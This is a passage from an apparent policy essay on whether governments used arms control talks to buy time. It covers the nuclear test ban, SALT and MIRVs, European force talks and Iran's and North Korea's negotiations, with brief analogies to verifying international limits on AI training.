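The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958, and public fear of radioactive fallout grew. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. That summer Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. President Eisenhower then offered to stop American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and talks on a permanent ban opened on 31 October. All three countries held last-minute tests in September and October.

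Nobody built the monitoring posts, so each government had to rely on its own intelligence to know whether the others were keeping their promise. At a meeting in April 1961, the CIA director told President Kennedy that detecting a small Soviet test would be a "matter of luck", according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified American documents (Burr and Montford, 2003).

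The negotiators in Geneva disagreed mainly about inspections. The Soviet Union at first wanted a veto over every inspection. It gave that up and in July 1960 offered three inspections a year, while the United States and Britain asked for 20. By January 1963 the Americans were asking for eight to ten, and Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but the Soviet delegation would not go above three.

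Both sides had real reasons for their positions. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that foreign inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". In January 1959 the Americans announced that, according to new data, underground explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. Soviet delegates called this a diversion, and Secretary of State Dulles expected it to look like "a breach of faith". The American analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Their late technical objection looked like a stalling tactic but was an honest error, although officials who wanted to resume testing were quick to use it.

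Some Americans also valued the talks for reasons other than a treaty. When John McCone, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed seeking a ban on atmospheric tests only, Dulles answered that the government had to keep asking for a complete ban for the sake of public relations, even if the chance of Soviet agreement was one in a hundred. Otherwise, he said, Washington would be blamed for the failure.

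### What Moscow prepared before September 1961

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, the United States learned of the announcement in advance through intelligence and used the time to draft a reply. The first Soviet explosion followed on 1 September.

A week later, American analysts tried to reconstruct the decision in the State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961). They judged that Moscow had probably decided in late July, after many months of contingency work at the test sites, and that its negotiators had shown no interest in a treaty since early spring. They thought Soviet leaders had wanted to test warheads for missile defence and to frighten the West during the Berlin crisis, and had at first expected the Americans to resume testing soon and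 take the blame.

If the analysts were right, Soviet diplomats spent about five months negotiating a treaty that their government no longer wanted. But the analysts were inferring this from outside, and a government that hoped for a treaty might also have kept its test sites ready. Kennedy did something similar in late July, when he decided to try diplomacy again while preparing for tests "not earlier than 1962". In early August he told his National Security Council that the United States should "clearly resume testing fairly soon". A Soviet diplomat told an American counterpart that Moscow was reacting to Kennedy's military build-up and to a more advanced American weapons programme.

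The moratorium had kept both countries from testing, and American scientists had expected the United States to be ahead in nearly every class of weapon when it began. The Soviet Union's preparations helped it mainly by letting it choose when to resume testing. American analysts put its first explosion at about 150 kilotons, and on 30 October it set off a weapon of 50,000 kilotons (50 megatons). The first American test was an underground explosion of 2.6 kilotons on 15 September, and the United States did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962. British and American experts still thought that the United States was ahead overall, but that the Soviet Union could overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. A government that pauses AI development on a promise alone would face the same danger if its rival kept a large training run ready to start.

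### A partial treaty in 1963 and a complete one in 1996

The United States had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space in 1959, 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. By then the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had alarmed both governments, and Khrushchev and Kennedy were exchanging private messages. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on a text in Moscow, and their governments signed it on 5 August. The treaty left underground tests legal, so each country could use its own instruments to check compliance, and the negotiators did not have to agree on a number of inspections.

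Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, uses this case to argue that governments should keep deadlocked talks going. In his account, the delegations kept meeting without prospect of success and so were ready when the political mood changed. Burr and Montford's documents support only part of this. The three-power conference in Geneva adjourned indefinitely in early 1962, a new 18-nation committee also failed, and the leaders reached the breakthrough using private messages and special envoys. But the Americans and British had already presented a draft of the limited treaty in August 1962. The earlier technical work seems to have mattered more than unbroken meetings. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, draws a similar conclusion from interviews with 21 negotiators and other experts, who described treaties as the product of years or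 decades of preparation before a political opening.

The partial treaty ended American, British and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, but it did little to slow the development of new weapons. Underground testing became routine, and the American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only after the White House accepted their conditions on further tests. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made it easier for both superpowers to go on developing nuclear arms.

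A treaty against all nuclear tests followed in 1996. Its Annex 2 lists 44 states with nuclear reactors, all of which must ratify the treaty before it enters into force. Nine ratifications have been missing since Russia withdrew its own in 2023. The United States, Russia, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but are not currently parties, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Any of the nine can point to the others as a reason to wait.

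American opponents of ratification argued that nobody could verify the ban. That was a serious objection in 1959 but a much weaker one by 2003, when instruments could detect explosions above one kiloton with "high probability". People can still sincerely disagree about smaller tests. The delay has done less harm than it might have because the main nuclear powers voluntarily stopped testing in the 1990s and most of the treaty's monitoring network is already operating.

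### The talks that left out MIRVs

In the 1960s each long-range missile could hit only one target. American engineers were developing a way to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. They called these warheads multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs. President Johnson approved the programme in January 1965, partly to overwhelm the missile defences that the Soviet Union was expected to build.

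The Soviet Union was the first to delay talks on limiting such weapons. Johnson proposed them in January 1967, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, accepted in principle a month later. When the two men met that summer, Kosygin changed the subject whenever Johnson brought up the talks. The Americans had 1,054 launchers for land-based missiles, and they expected the Soviet Union to have no more than about 550 by mid-1968. Kieninger (2016) concludes in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* that Soviet leaders were building quickly and wanted to reach parity before they negotiated.

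Kosygin signalled in June 1968 that he was ready for talks. On 16 August the Americans held their first MIRV flight test. A few days later a Soviet-led army invaded Czechoslovakia, and the invasion ended hopes of starting talks that autumn. Richard Nixon then won the presidency. He tied the talks to Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War, and his administration took until November 1969 to open the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

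The delay mattered because a MIRV ban would be hard to verify once testing was finished. Satellites and radar could detect a flight test, but nobody could tell from a distance whether a missile in its silo held one warhead or several. By June 1969 the Americans had carried out seven MIRV tests of their Minuteman missile and had scheduled 21 more for the following year. They finished in the summer of 1970, a few months after full negotiations began. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, told the National Security Archive that a limit was still barely possible when SALT opened, but that a ban would have required a great Soviet sacrifice once the Americans had a weapon ready to deploy. By waiting for parity in launchers, Moscow had missed a chance to negotiate before the first American test.

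A cap on AI training could become harder to enforce in the same way, because inspectors can watch a large data centre more easily than they can find a copy of a finished model.

### An offer made to fail

Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, wanted to freeze both sides' weapons, including MIRVs, but Nixon forbade him to propose it. In October 1969 the president told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that MIRVs were the one issue on which "we really want to hold the line". The following spring the Senate voted 72 to 6 for an immediate suspension of new deployments, and the White House needed to show that it had tried to limit them.

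In April 1970 the two delegations exchanged proposals that differed on everything except deployment.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing MIRVs | Banned | Allowed |
| Producing MIRVs | Allowed | Banned |
| Deploying MIRVs | Banned | Banned |
| On-site inspection | Required | None |

Each side made an offer that protected the stage of weapons work it needed. The American offer would have let the United States stockpile a weapon it had already tested while preventing the Soviet Union from developing one. The Soviet offer would have let Moscow catch up on testing, and nobody could have checked the offer's ban on production.

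Kieninger argues from White House records that Nixon and Kissinger included inspections in their offer because they expected Moscow to refuse them. An American delegate told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the delegation had asked to add a production ban, which would have made the offer more even, and that Washington refused.

Some officials sincerely doubted that the United States could verify a MIRV ban without inspectors. The Joint Chiefs had been asking for on-site inspections since 1967, before Nixon took office. But the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Kissinger's own scientific advisers and an outside committee led by the former diplomat John McCloy all thought that American intelligence could monitor a ban well enough. Spiers (1970) advised in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a State Department memo written the month before the offer, that a MIRV ban and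 very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. The White House could therefore use a real technical dispute to prevent a ban that it opposed for other reasons.

It is less certain whether Moscow would have accepted a fairer offer. The delegate interviewed by WGBH said senior Soviet officials later told him they thought their government would have agreed to stop testing. Kissinger defended his decision in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control*, writing that the Soviets had ignored American hints about a ban. Soviet delegates had indeed not raised the subject in the first round of talks in 1969. In an interview for American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, a Soviet SALT expert said Moscow had pressed for limits, but the proposals he pointed to came during SALT II, after 1972.

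The Soviet Union was developing MIRVs too. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, uses Soviet archives to date the start of work on its three main MIRV missiles to 1969 and 1970. Soviet officials chose these missiles after a bitter internal debate over whether to keep vulnerable missiles, which would be useful mainly for striking first, or build ones that could survive an attack. Podvig finds that they chose to build survivable missiles and put them in hardened silos. His evidence shows that the Soviet Union was building weapons during the talks, but not that it was using the talks to hide a plan for a first strike, as many Americans later believed.

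### The Interim Agreement and its aftermath

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and a five-year Interim Agreement. The treaty limited each country to two missile-defence sites. The Interim Agreement capped missile launchers at roughly existing levels, which allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 for land-based missiles and the United States 1,054. It did not limit MIRVs.

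American officials regarded this as an advantage. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), notes for explaining the agreement, described it as "stopping at least part of their programs while we continue our own". In June Kissinger's deputy calculated that MIRVs gave the United States about 5,900 warheads on its missiles, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Kissinger told senators that the American lead would last as long as the agreement did.

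The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deployed them in 1974, about four years after the United States did. The American arms control agency, which supported a ban, had predicted in 1969 that the Soviet Union would have eight-warhead missiles by 1978, so even supporters of a ban had overestimated how long the American lead would last. By 1978–79 Soviet land-based missiles carried more than 3,000 warheads, compared with about 2,200 on American land-based missiles in the mid-1970s.

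Kissinger now wanted the limit on MIRVs he had helped prevent. In May 1973 he asked Brezhnev to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the Americans kept theirs, and Brezhnev refused. That August Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". In November 1974 the two countries agreed in outline that each could have up to 1,320 launchers with MIRVs.

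Kieninger calls the American decision a mistake that defeated its own purpose. The historian John Maurer presents it as a coherent policy of using arms control to steer competition towards areas where the United States was strong. His article *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that governments pursue through arms control talks (disarmament, stability and advantage) and argues that Nixon pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. James Cameron gives more weight to the superpowers' shared interest in managing the international system together.

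The three accounts disagree more about motives and results than about what happened. Maurer is probably right that Nixon and Kissinger acted deliberately, but the two men misjudged how quickly Moscow would follow. Podvig's findings complicate Kieninger's view of the harm. Soviet missiles were much less accurate than American intelligence believed. It credited them with an ability to destroy American silos that they barely reached a decade later, in 1991. The United States also kept more strategic warheads overall. Still, fear of the Soviet build-up led it to spend heavily on new missiles and made the second SALT agreement harder to defend at home.

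By 1970 both governments wanted a SALT agreement, which they later signed, so neither was stalling the talks as a whole. But the White House kept one particular weapon out of the agreement until that weapon was ready. A rival that watched only the pace of the talks would have missed this.

### Building in order to trade

A government that starts a weapons programme during talks often calls it a bargaining chip, meaning a weapon it is building in order to trade away. The argument has some logic, because a party with nothing to stop has little to offer, and a visible programme makes the failure of talks worse for the other side.

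American missile defence is the best example from SALT. In August 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking the Safeguard system, which was to protect American missile silos. Moscow twice offered a separate deal on missile defences in 1970, but Kissinger held out because he wanted Soviet offensive missiles included. The final deal limited both. The United States gave up less than it seemed to, though, because the administration could not have got the full system through Congress, as it conceded in notes from 1972.

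The Americans never traded away MIRVs. Defending the decision, Kissinger wrote that the government had been reluctant to give up the only offensive programme it had money for. By 1974 he was privately considering offering to cancel a new bomber or submarine, because Washington had nothing else to trade for Soviet restraint.

A programme can serve as a bargaining chip only if its owner would stop it, and the best time to find out is before testing is finished. Once testing is finished, a deal that stops both sides leaves the owner ahead, so the other side will want to catch up before agreeing. The owner can also become attached to the weapon, because its armed forces have made plans around it. NATO at least made the trade public in 1979, when it decided to prepare missiles for Europe while offering to negotiate them away.

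If an AI developer says it is building a huge data centre "to strengthen our negotiators", rivals can test the claim by offering to accept limits in return for a halt. The developer should be able to say which limit on its rival would make it stop.

### Sixteen years without a troop agreement

The talks on conventional forces in Europe started slowly. NATO called for exploratory talks in May 1970 and again in 1971, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Mutual Balance Force Reduction in Europe*. NATO issued formal invitations in November 1972, and the Soviet Union replied in January 1973. The negotiations on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) opened in Vienna that year and ended in 1989 without an agreement.

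In the talks on cutting forces in Central Europe, both sides gained by keeping what they had, and neither needed the talks as cover for building something new. Washington had proposed them to stop its allies from cutting their forces on their own, and by Min's account both Washington and Moscow expected them to languish. The talks still addressed a real dispute. The Warsaw Pact had more troops in the region, so NATO wanted it to make larger cuts, while the Eastern side preferred equal ones. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact presented troop figures well over 100,000 below NATO's estimates. Neither side could prove its count without inspections, which Moscow resisted.

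A dispute about inspections can explain a deadlock, but not why both governments tolerated it for so long. They were under little pressure to end it because failure let them keep forces that neither wanted to cut by much, so I don't think the length of the talks proves that a deal was available.

### Why the next treaty took 20 months

The successor talks, on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), began in March 1989. On 19 November 1990 the leaders of 22 NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed a treaty that lowered Warsaw Pact arms to NATO's level and required the destruction of excess equipment.

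The Soviet position on inspections had changed first. In September 1986 Moscow accepted the Stockholm Document, which let other countries inspect large military exercises on Soviet territory and gave the Soviet Union no right to refuse. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, it was the first multinational agreement in which the Soviet Union allowed such inspections. If inspections had been the only obstacle, the MBFR negotiators could have finished in the next two and a half years, although governments were by then already preparing a new forum.

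Moscow had also begun to see its large army as a burden, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, wanted to spend less on it. In a 1994 interview on the Federation of American Scientists site, the Soviet negotiator Oleg Grinevsky recalled that cuts would save considerable money, but that nearly everyone else in the debate opposed giving up an "overwhelming military advantage" in Europe. This account is consistent with Min's explanation of MBFR, since a government that values its military advantage has little reason to hurry until it finds that advantage expensive.

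Sokov credits the new mandate, which let the parties leave old quarrels behind. It probably helped, but the same governments could have negotiated one much earlier if they had wanted to. Moscow also had less to lose as events unfolded. Kramer (2025) describes how the Warsaw Pact was robust in 1985, when its members renewed it for 30 years, but became obsolete after the political upheaval of 1989–90 in Eastern Europe and dissolved in 1991. By the time the negotiators finished, several governments on the Eastern side no longer wanted to fight alongside Moscow.

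Ratification took almost two years, longer than the negotiations. The last two states completed it on 30 October 1992, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

Even these quick talks left time for evasion. Days before the signing, the Heritage Foundation's *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* objected that the Soviet Union had moved weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the treaty's area, since the negotiations began. The foundation, a conservative American think tank that opposed signing without further guarantees, reported that Moscow had offered only vague assurances that it would destroy or convert most of these weapons. If the negotiators had agreed at the start to count every weapon in the area on the day the talks opened, moving weapons out would have gained Moscow nothing.

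## Did Iran and North Korea use talks to buy time?

Iran used talks to buy time in 2003 and 2004, according to its own chief negotiator. The evidence about its later talks and North Korea's is more mixed. Iran has negotiated over its nuclear programme several times in two decades, sometimes under a freeze that inspectors checked and sometimes with no freeze, so we can compare how much it built in each case.

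The main dispute in the Iranian talks was over uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium is 0.7% uranium-235, most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a weapon typically needs about 90%. Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. The early stages take most of the effort, so a country with uranium enriched to 60% has already done nearly all the work of making weapons-grade material.

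### Isfahan, 2003–05

In 2002 an exile group revealed two secret nuclear sites in Iran, and in September 2003 the IAEA's board responded to Iran's evasions with a strongly worded resolution. Kane (2006), in *Nuclear Decision-Making in Iran*, reports that Iran's leaders expected their case to reach the UN Security Council even if they cooperated fully, so they discussed how to delay that. Hassan Rouhani, later Iran's president, led the talks with Britain, France and Germany, and on 21 October 2003 he agreed to suspend enrichment.

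Rouhani explained the strategy in a speech to senior officials, which Kane dates to October or November 2004. The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words* gives extracts in English. He said that Iran had suspended only activities where it had no technical problems, and that during the talks it had kept installing equipment at a plant in Isfahan that turns uranium ore concentrate into gas for centrifuges. "By creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work", he said. According to Kane's extracts, Rouhani also said that Iran had gone from about 150 working centrifuges to about 500 since the talks began. He argued that even fruitless talks would put off the Security Council for a year and leave time to work on the technology.

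Kane takes the speech as confirmation that Iran used the talks as a smokescreen. Peter Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA at the time of the talks, disagrees in *Did Hassan Rouhani Dupe Europe in 2003?* He points out that the 2003 agreement left the agency to define enrichment. The Europeans hoped for a definition that would stop work at the plant at Isfahan. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, chose a narrower one that covered running and installing centrifuges but not building them or converting ore. Iran could therefore finish the plant without breaking its promise.

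Both readings can be true, because a party can stall without cheating. Iran kept to the text and still gained from the delay. Rouhani may have exaggerated the gain, since he was defending his record to officials who thought he had conceded too much. He also said that a deal accepting Iran's fuel production would be "very desirable", so buying time was not his only aim. But the loophole mattered whatever his motive, and an AI treaty that left "training" undefined would have a similar one.

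The Europeans spent a year trying to close the loophole, and in Paris in November 2004 Iran agreed to extend the suspension to making and assembling centrifuges and to converting uranium. Delay then suited the Europeans, because the programme stood still while they talked. In March 2005 Iran proposed to resume limited enrichment under close monitoring, and the Europeans refused. Jenkins writes that the refusal convinced Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that the Europeans wanted to make the suspension permanent. That August Iran restarted the Isfahan plant.

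Enrichment grew quickly after the suspension ended. A column hostile to Rouhani in The Jewish Press (2013) quotes the IAEA's count for 13 May 2007, when Iran was running 1,312 centrifuges in eight groups of 164. The IAEA also reported that, since early 2006, it had not received the information Iran used to provide on making and assembling centrifuges. Inspectors could therefore see much less of the programme after the freeze ended.

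### The interim deal of November 2013

In the following years, Iran negotiated on and off with six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) with no freeze in place. By November 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, roughly half of them in use, and nearly 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20%.

That month the seven governments signed an interim deal to freeze the programme while they negotiated a full agreement. Iran promised to stop enriching above 5%, to dilute half of its uranium enriched to 20% and turn the rest into a solid that is harder to enrich further, and to install no more centrifuges. Inspectors gained daily access to its two enrichment plants. In return, the six powers suspended some sanctions and released part of Iran's frozen oil money in instalments.

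The interim nuclear deal with Iran took effect on 20 January 2014 and was meant to last six months. The negotiators missed their deadlines in July 2014, November 2014 and June 2015, extended the deal each time, and concluded the full agreement on 14 July 2015. Critics in Israel and the US Congress warned that Iran would stretch out the talks to collect money. Iran did receive about $700 million a month during the extensions.

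But the extra year gave Iran little nuclear progress. By July 2014 it had no gas enriched to 20% left, and it added no centrifuges to its enrichment plants. The freeze had gaps, but inspectors saw them. In November 2014 the IAEA reported that Iran had fed gas into a new type of centrifuge at a research plant. The United States complained, and Iran stopped. The stock of gas enriched to 5% grew by about a fifth before Iran converted the excess, just in time for the June 2015 deadline. The six powers could accept three missed deadlines because each extension cost them money and eased some of the sanctions pressure, but took away little of the time they would have to stop an Iranian bomb.

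### The 2015 agreement and its snapback

The full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges at one plant, 3.67% enrichment, and a 300 kg stockpile of enriched uranium gas. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched material to Russia. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months.

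The negotiators also had to plan for Iran breaking the agreement. Russia or China could veto an ordinary Security Council resolution to restore UN sanctions, so the negotiators created a mechanism called snapback. Any participant could report a serious violation to the Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. If the complaining government had a permanent seat, it could veto that vote. Iran therefore could not avoid sanctions by dragging out a debate in the Council.

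Snapback restrained Iran, but the United States faced no similar mechanism. President Trump left the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran stayed within them for another year, then exceeded them in steps from July 2019. According to the Iran Primer's *Timeline*, neither Trump's economic pressure nor President Biden's renewed diplomacy contained the programme.

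### A nearly finished text, 2021–22

Talks on restoring the agreement opened in Vienna in April 2021, with no freeze. Iran had already cut back inspections in February. Days after the talks began, sabotage damaged its main enrichment plant at Natanz, and Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%. According to Israel Hayom's *Rouhani* (2021), Rouhani, who was near the end of his presidency, promised to return to 3.67% if the other side went back to honouring the deal. That made the 60% uranium a bargaining chip, since he had stated his terms for giving it up.

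The next month Iran's president announced that "the main agreement has been done", but other delegations still saw problems, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran's president claims 'major issues like sanctions' resolved in nuclear talks* (2021). Iran then elected a new president, and the talks stopped for five months. By March 2022 diplomats again described the text as almost complete. Russia delayed it by demanding guarantees for its own trade with Iran. Iran wanted Washington to take the Revolutionary Guards off its list of terrorist organisations and the IAEA to close an investigation into undeclared uranium. In July Iran International, an opposition broadcaster, reported Washington's claim that a final draft had been on offer for seven months, and critics' view that Iran was dragging out the talks to expand its programme.

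Iran had no uranium enriched to 60% when the talks began. The IAEA reported that it had 33 kg in February 2022 and 56 kg that August. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the agency's cameras.

These figures fit the critics' view, but Iran had another reason to hesitate. It wanted a guarantee that the next American president would not leave the deal again, and Biden could not give one. Brewer (2026), in *Negotiating an Age of Conquest*, argues that short presidential terms encourage adversaries to put off a deal in the hope of better terms from a successor, and that polarised politics makes American withdrawals more likely. A government that doubts a deal will last loses less by waiting. Stalling, hard bargaining over guarantees, or disagreement within its leadership could explain Iran's conduct in 2022.

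### From deadline to war, 2025–26

In March 2025 Trump, back in office, wrote to Khamenei demanding an agreement within two months. Talks began in Oman on 12 April, again without a freeze, and in late May Trump said the two sides were close to an agreement. The IAEA reported that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had grown from 275 kg in early February to 409 kg by mid-May. Israel attacked on 13 June, 62 days after the talks opened, and American bombers joined the attack nine days later.

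The IAEA estimated that Iran had 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60% on the day of the attack. At the pace of those months, it would have added about 80 kg during the two months of talks. By the agency's measure, about 42 kg is enough for a bomb if enriched further, so Iran gained nearly enough for two bombs. Until it passed, the American deadline did not limit this growth. Dong's model also has only two parties, and the one that decides whether to strike takes part in the talks. In this case Israel, which was not part of the talks, struck first.

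The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that were in use, and Iran stopped letting inspectors into the bombed sites. Britain, France and Germany's right to use snapback was due to expire in October 2025. They offered to extend that date if Iran resumed talks and inspections and accounted for its uranium. They judged that it had not done so and triggered snapback in late August. Had they waited, Iran could have escaped the threat by stretching out the discussion for a few more weeks. UN sanctions returned in late September but did not bring the inspectors back.

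Washington and Tehran negotiated again in February 2026. The United States was meanwhile assembling its largest force of warplanes in the region in decades, according to the Associated Press's *A timeline of tensions over Iran's nuclear program* (2026). A new round was due on 26 February, and on 28 February the United States and Israel attacked. Brewer says the administration had avoided compromise, expecting more pressure to bring a better deal. Talks that give one side time to move its forces into position look like stalling by that side, but a visible build-up is also an ordinary way to press for a deal. Iran's complaint is the headline of Stephen N R's *'All negotiations with the US have ended up with war'* (2026). If Iran believes this, it will find future American offers to talk harder to accept.

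On 17 June 2026 the two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. It would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Nuclear talks were to continue, but fighting resumed on 8 July. *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reports that by November each government was acting as if delay would help it. Trump expected a naval blockade to wear Iran down, while Iran drew confidence from his party's losses in the midterm elections. Iran's foreign minister saw no need to meet the Americans, and Trump said he needed no deal, according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

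Inspectors cannot tell what Iran is doing with this time. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the highly enriched uranium is unaccounted for and that the only site inspectors visited in the last quarter was the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the agency does not know exactly where a new enrichment plant at Isfahan is, although Iran declared it the day before Israel's first attack. Inspectors have noted regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels there, where they believe Iran stores much of its enriched uranium.

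### What Iran built with and without a freeze

Iran's talks are the closest thing in the history of arms control to a natural experiment on stalling. The table covers the five periods with comparable figures or a clear record.

| Talks | Freeze | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2003 – Nov 2004 | Narrow | About 150 centrifuges ready | About 500 ready, Isfahan plant complete |
| Nov 2004 – Aug 2005 | Broad | Centrifuge production and uranium conversion suspended | Suspended until Iran ended the freeze |
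| Jan 2014 – July 2015 | Broad, with daily inspections | About 200 kg of gas at 20%, 19,000 centrifuges | No gas at 20%, 19,000 centrifuges |
| Apr 2021 – Aug 2022 | None | No uranium at 60% | 56 kg at 60% |
| Apr – June 2025 | None | About 360 kg at 60% (estimated) | About 441 kg at 60% |

Iran's nuclear programme grew whenever Iran was free to expand it, and stood still or shrank during both broad freezes. Iran gained less enriched uranium in 18 months of talks under a freeze than in two months of talks without one.

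The comparison is imperfect because governments did not accept freezes at random. Iran accepted one in 2013 after electing Rouhani, who had promised to get sanctions lifted, and after Washington had signalled in secret talks that it might tolerate some enrichment. A government that wants a deal may build more slowly even without a freeze. The 2003–05 talks are the best evidence against this objection, because the government and the negotiator stayed the same while the terms of the freeze changed. Work at Isfahan continued only while the terms permitted it.

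The periods also differed in other ways. Iran started enriching to 60% after the sabotage at Natanz, so some of the growth in 2021 was retaliation and might not have happened in a quieter year. Iran was also reacting to sanctions, which the interim deal had eased in the earlier period. Its newer centrifuges enriched faster than those it had in 2014, which makes the later growth look larger. The freezes covered only the activities named in their texts, and Iran went on developing missiles throughout. The figures also don't show any work it may have hidden from inspectors.

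A freeze might also prolong talks, because neither side feels much urgency. The interim deal lasted three times as long as planned, and in 2005 the Europeans were content to wait. Longer talks are a problem if the freeze could collapse, as Iran's did in August 2005. A freeze does not ensure a treaty, but in Iran's case it greatly reduced the progress its nuclear programme made in each month without one.

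### North Korea and the Six-Party Talks

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States, North Korea froze operations at a reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon, which together could make plutonium for bombs, and let inspectors monitor them. In 2002 Washington accused it of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb, and the fuel oil deliveries promised under the agreement stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods that had been under seal. The Six-Party Talks, which also included South Korea, Japan, China and Russia, opened in August 2003 without a new freeze.

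In September 2005 North Korea promised in a joint statement to abandon its nuclear weapons. Days earlier the US Treasury had accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea, and about $25 million of the country's funds were soon frozen there. After a short session in November 2005, North Korea stayed away from the talks for a year. It tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

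Zhou and van Wyk see the bank dispute as a diversion from disarmament. In their account, the sanctions were a pretext, and Washington became entrapped. They think North Korea learned from its first test that another would not end the talks, and so tested again on 25 May 2009. It also divided its opponents. American diplomats wanted South Korea to reconsider a joint industrial zone and tours to a mountain resort in the North, which earned Pyongyang money, but Seoul continued both. Zhou and van Wyk also cite reports from September 2008, during a deadlock over inspections, that North Korea had nearly finished a new missile test site.

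The bank dispute is weaker evidence of stalling than they suggest. It began with an American decision, and the money was not returned until June 2007, partly because banks were afraid to handle it. Washington in effect tested North Korea's sincerity by meeting its demand, and in July North Korea shut down the Yongbyon reactor and let inspectors return. It then began disabling parts of the site, and in June 2008 it blew up the reactor's cooling tower.

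The next dispute, over how to check North Korea's declaration of its nuclear work, is harder to judge. Washington delayed taking North Korea off its terrorism list until the two sides agreed on inspection methods. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, acknowledged that her government had moved verification forward from a later phase of the deal. North Korea stopped disabling the site in protest. Washington removed the country from the list in October 2008, but in December North Korea would not accept written rules allowing inspectors to take samples, and the talks broke up and have not resumed. In April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, quit the talks after the Security Council criticised the launch, and expelled the inspectors again. Zhou and van Wyk's claim that North Korea expected the talks to survive a second nuclear test therefore fits badly with the timing, since it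 had quit them a month before that test.

The strongest evidence for the view that North Korea used talks to buy time came in November 2010, when it showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges. Hecker concluded that North Korea could not have built the plant so quickly without years of earlier work, some of which must have overlapped with the talks. The freezes at Yongbyon had covered plutonium but not uranium enrichment.

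### Did Washington stall too?

The United States was also slow to carry out its side of the 1994 agreement. It and its partners had promised North Korea two power reactors with a target date of 2003, but builders did not start pouring the foundations until August 2002. Fuel oil often arrived late because Congress was reluctant to pay for it. Some American officials had reportedly expected the North Korean government to collapse before the reactors were due, which would have given them a reason to delay.

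Leon Sigal, a scholar of the negotiations, describes North Korea as playing tit for tat, cooperating when Washington kept its promises and retaliating when Washington broke them. Hecker argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that North Korea pursued diplomacy and weapons at the same time, and that American governments repeatedly abandoned imperfect agreements without weighing the consequences. Iran's record fits the same pattern. Its stock of enriched uranium stayed under the 2015 agreement's cap for more than three years and began to climb a year after Washington left the agreement.

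Hecker, like Zhou and van Wyk, holds that North Korea kept working on weapons while it negotiated, but they differ over what Washington should have done about it. Zhou and van Wyk doubt that the talks were worth continuing, while Hecker thinks that abandoning a partial freeze made things worse. The record for plutonium favours Hecker, because the Yongbyon reactor made none while inspectors monitored it from 1994 to 2002 and from 2007 to 2009, and it was back in use after each freeze ended. No such comparison is possible for enrichment, because neither freeze covered it.

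## What do the chemical and biological weapons talks show?

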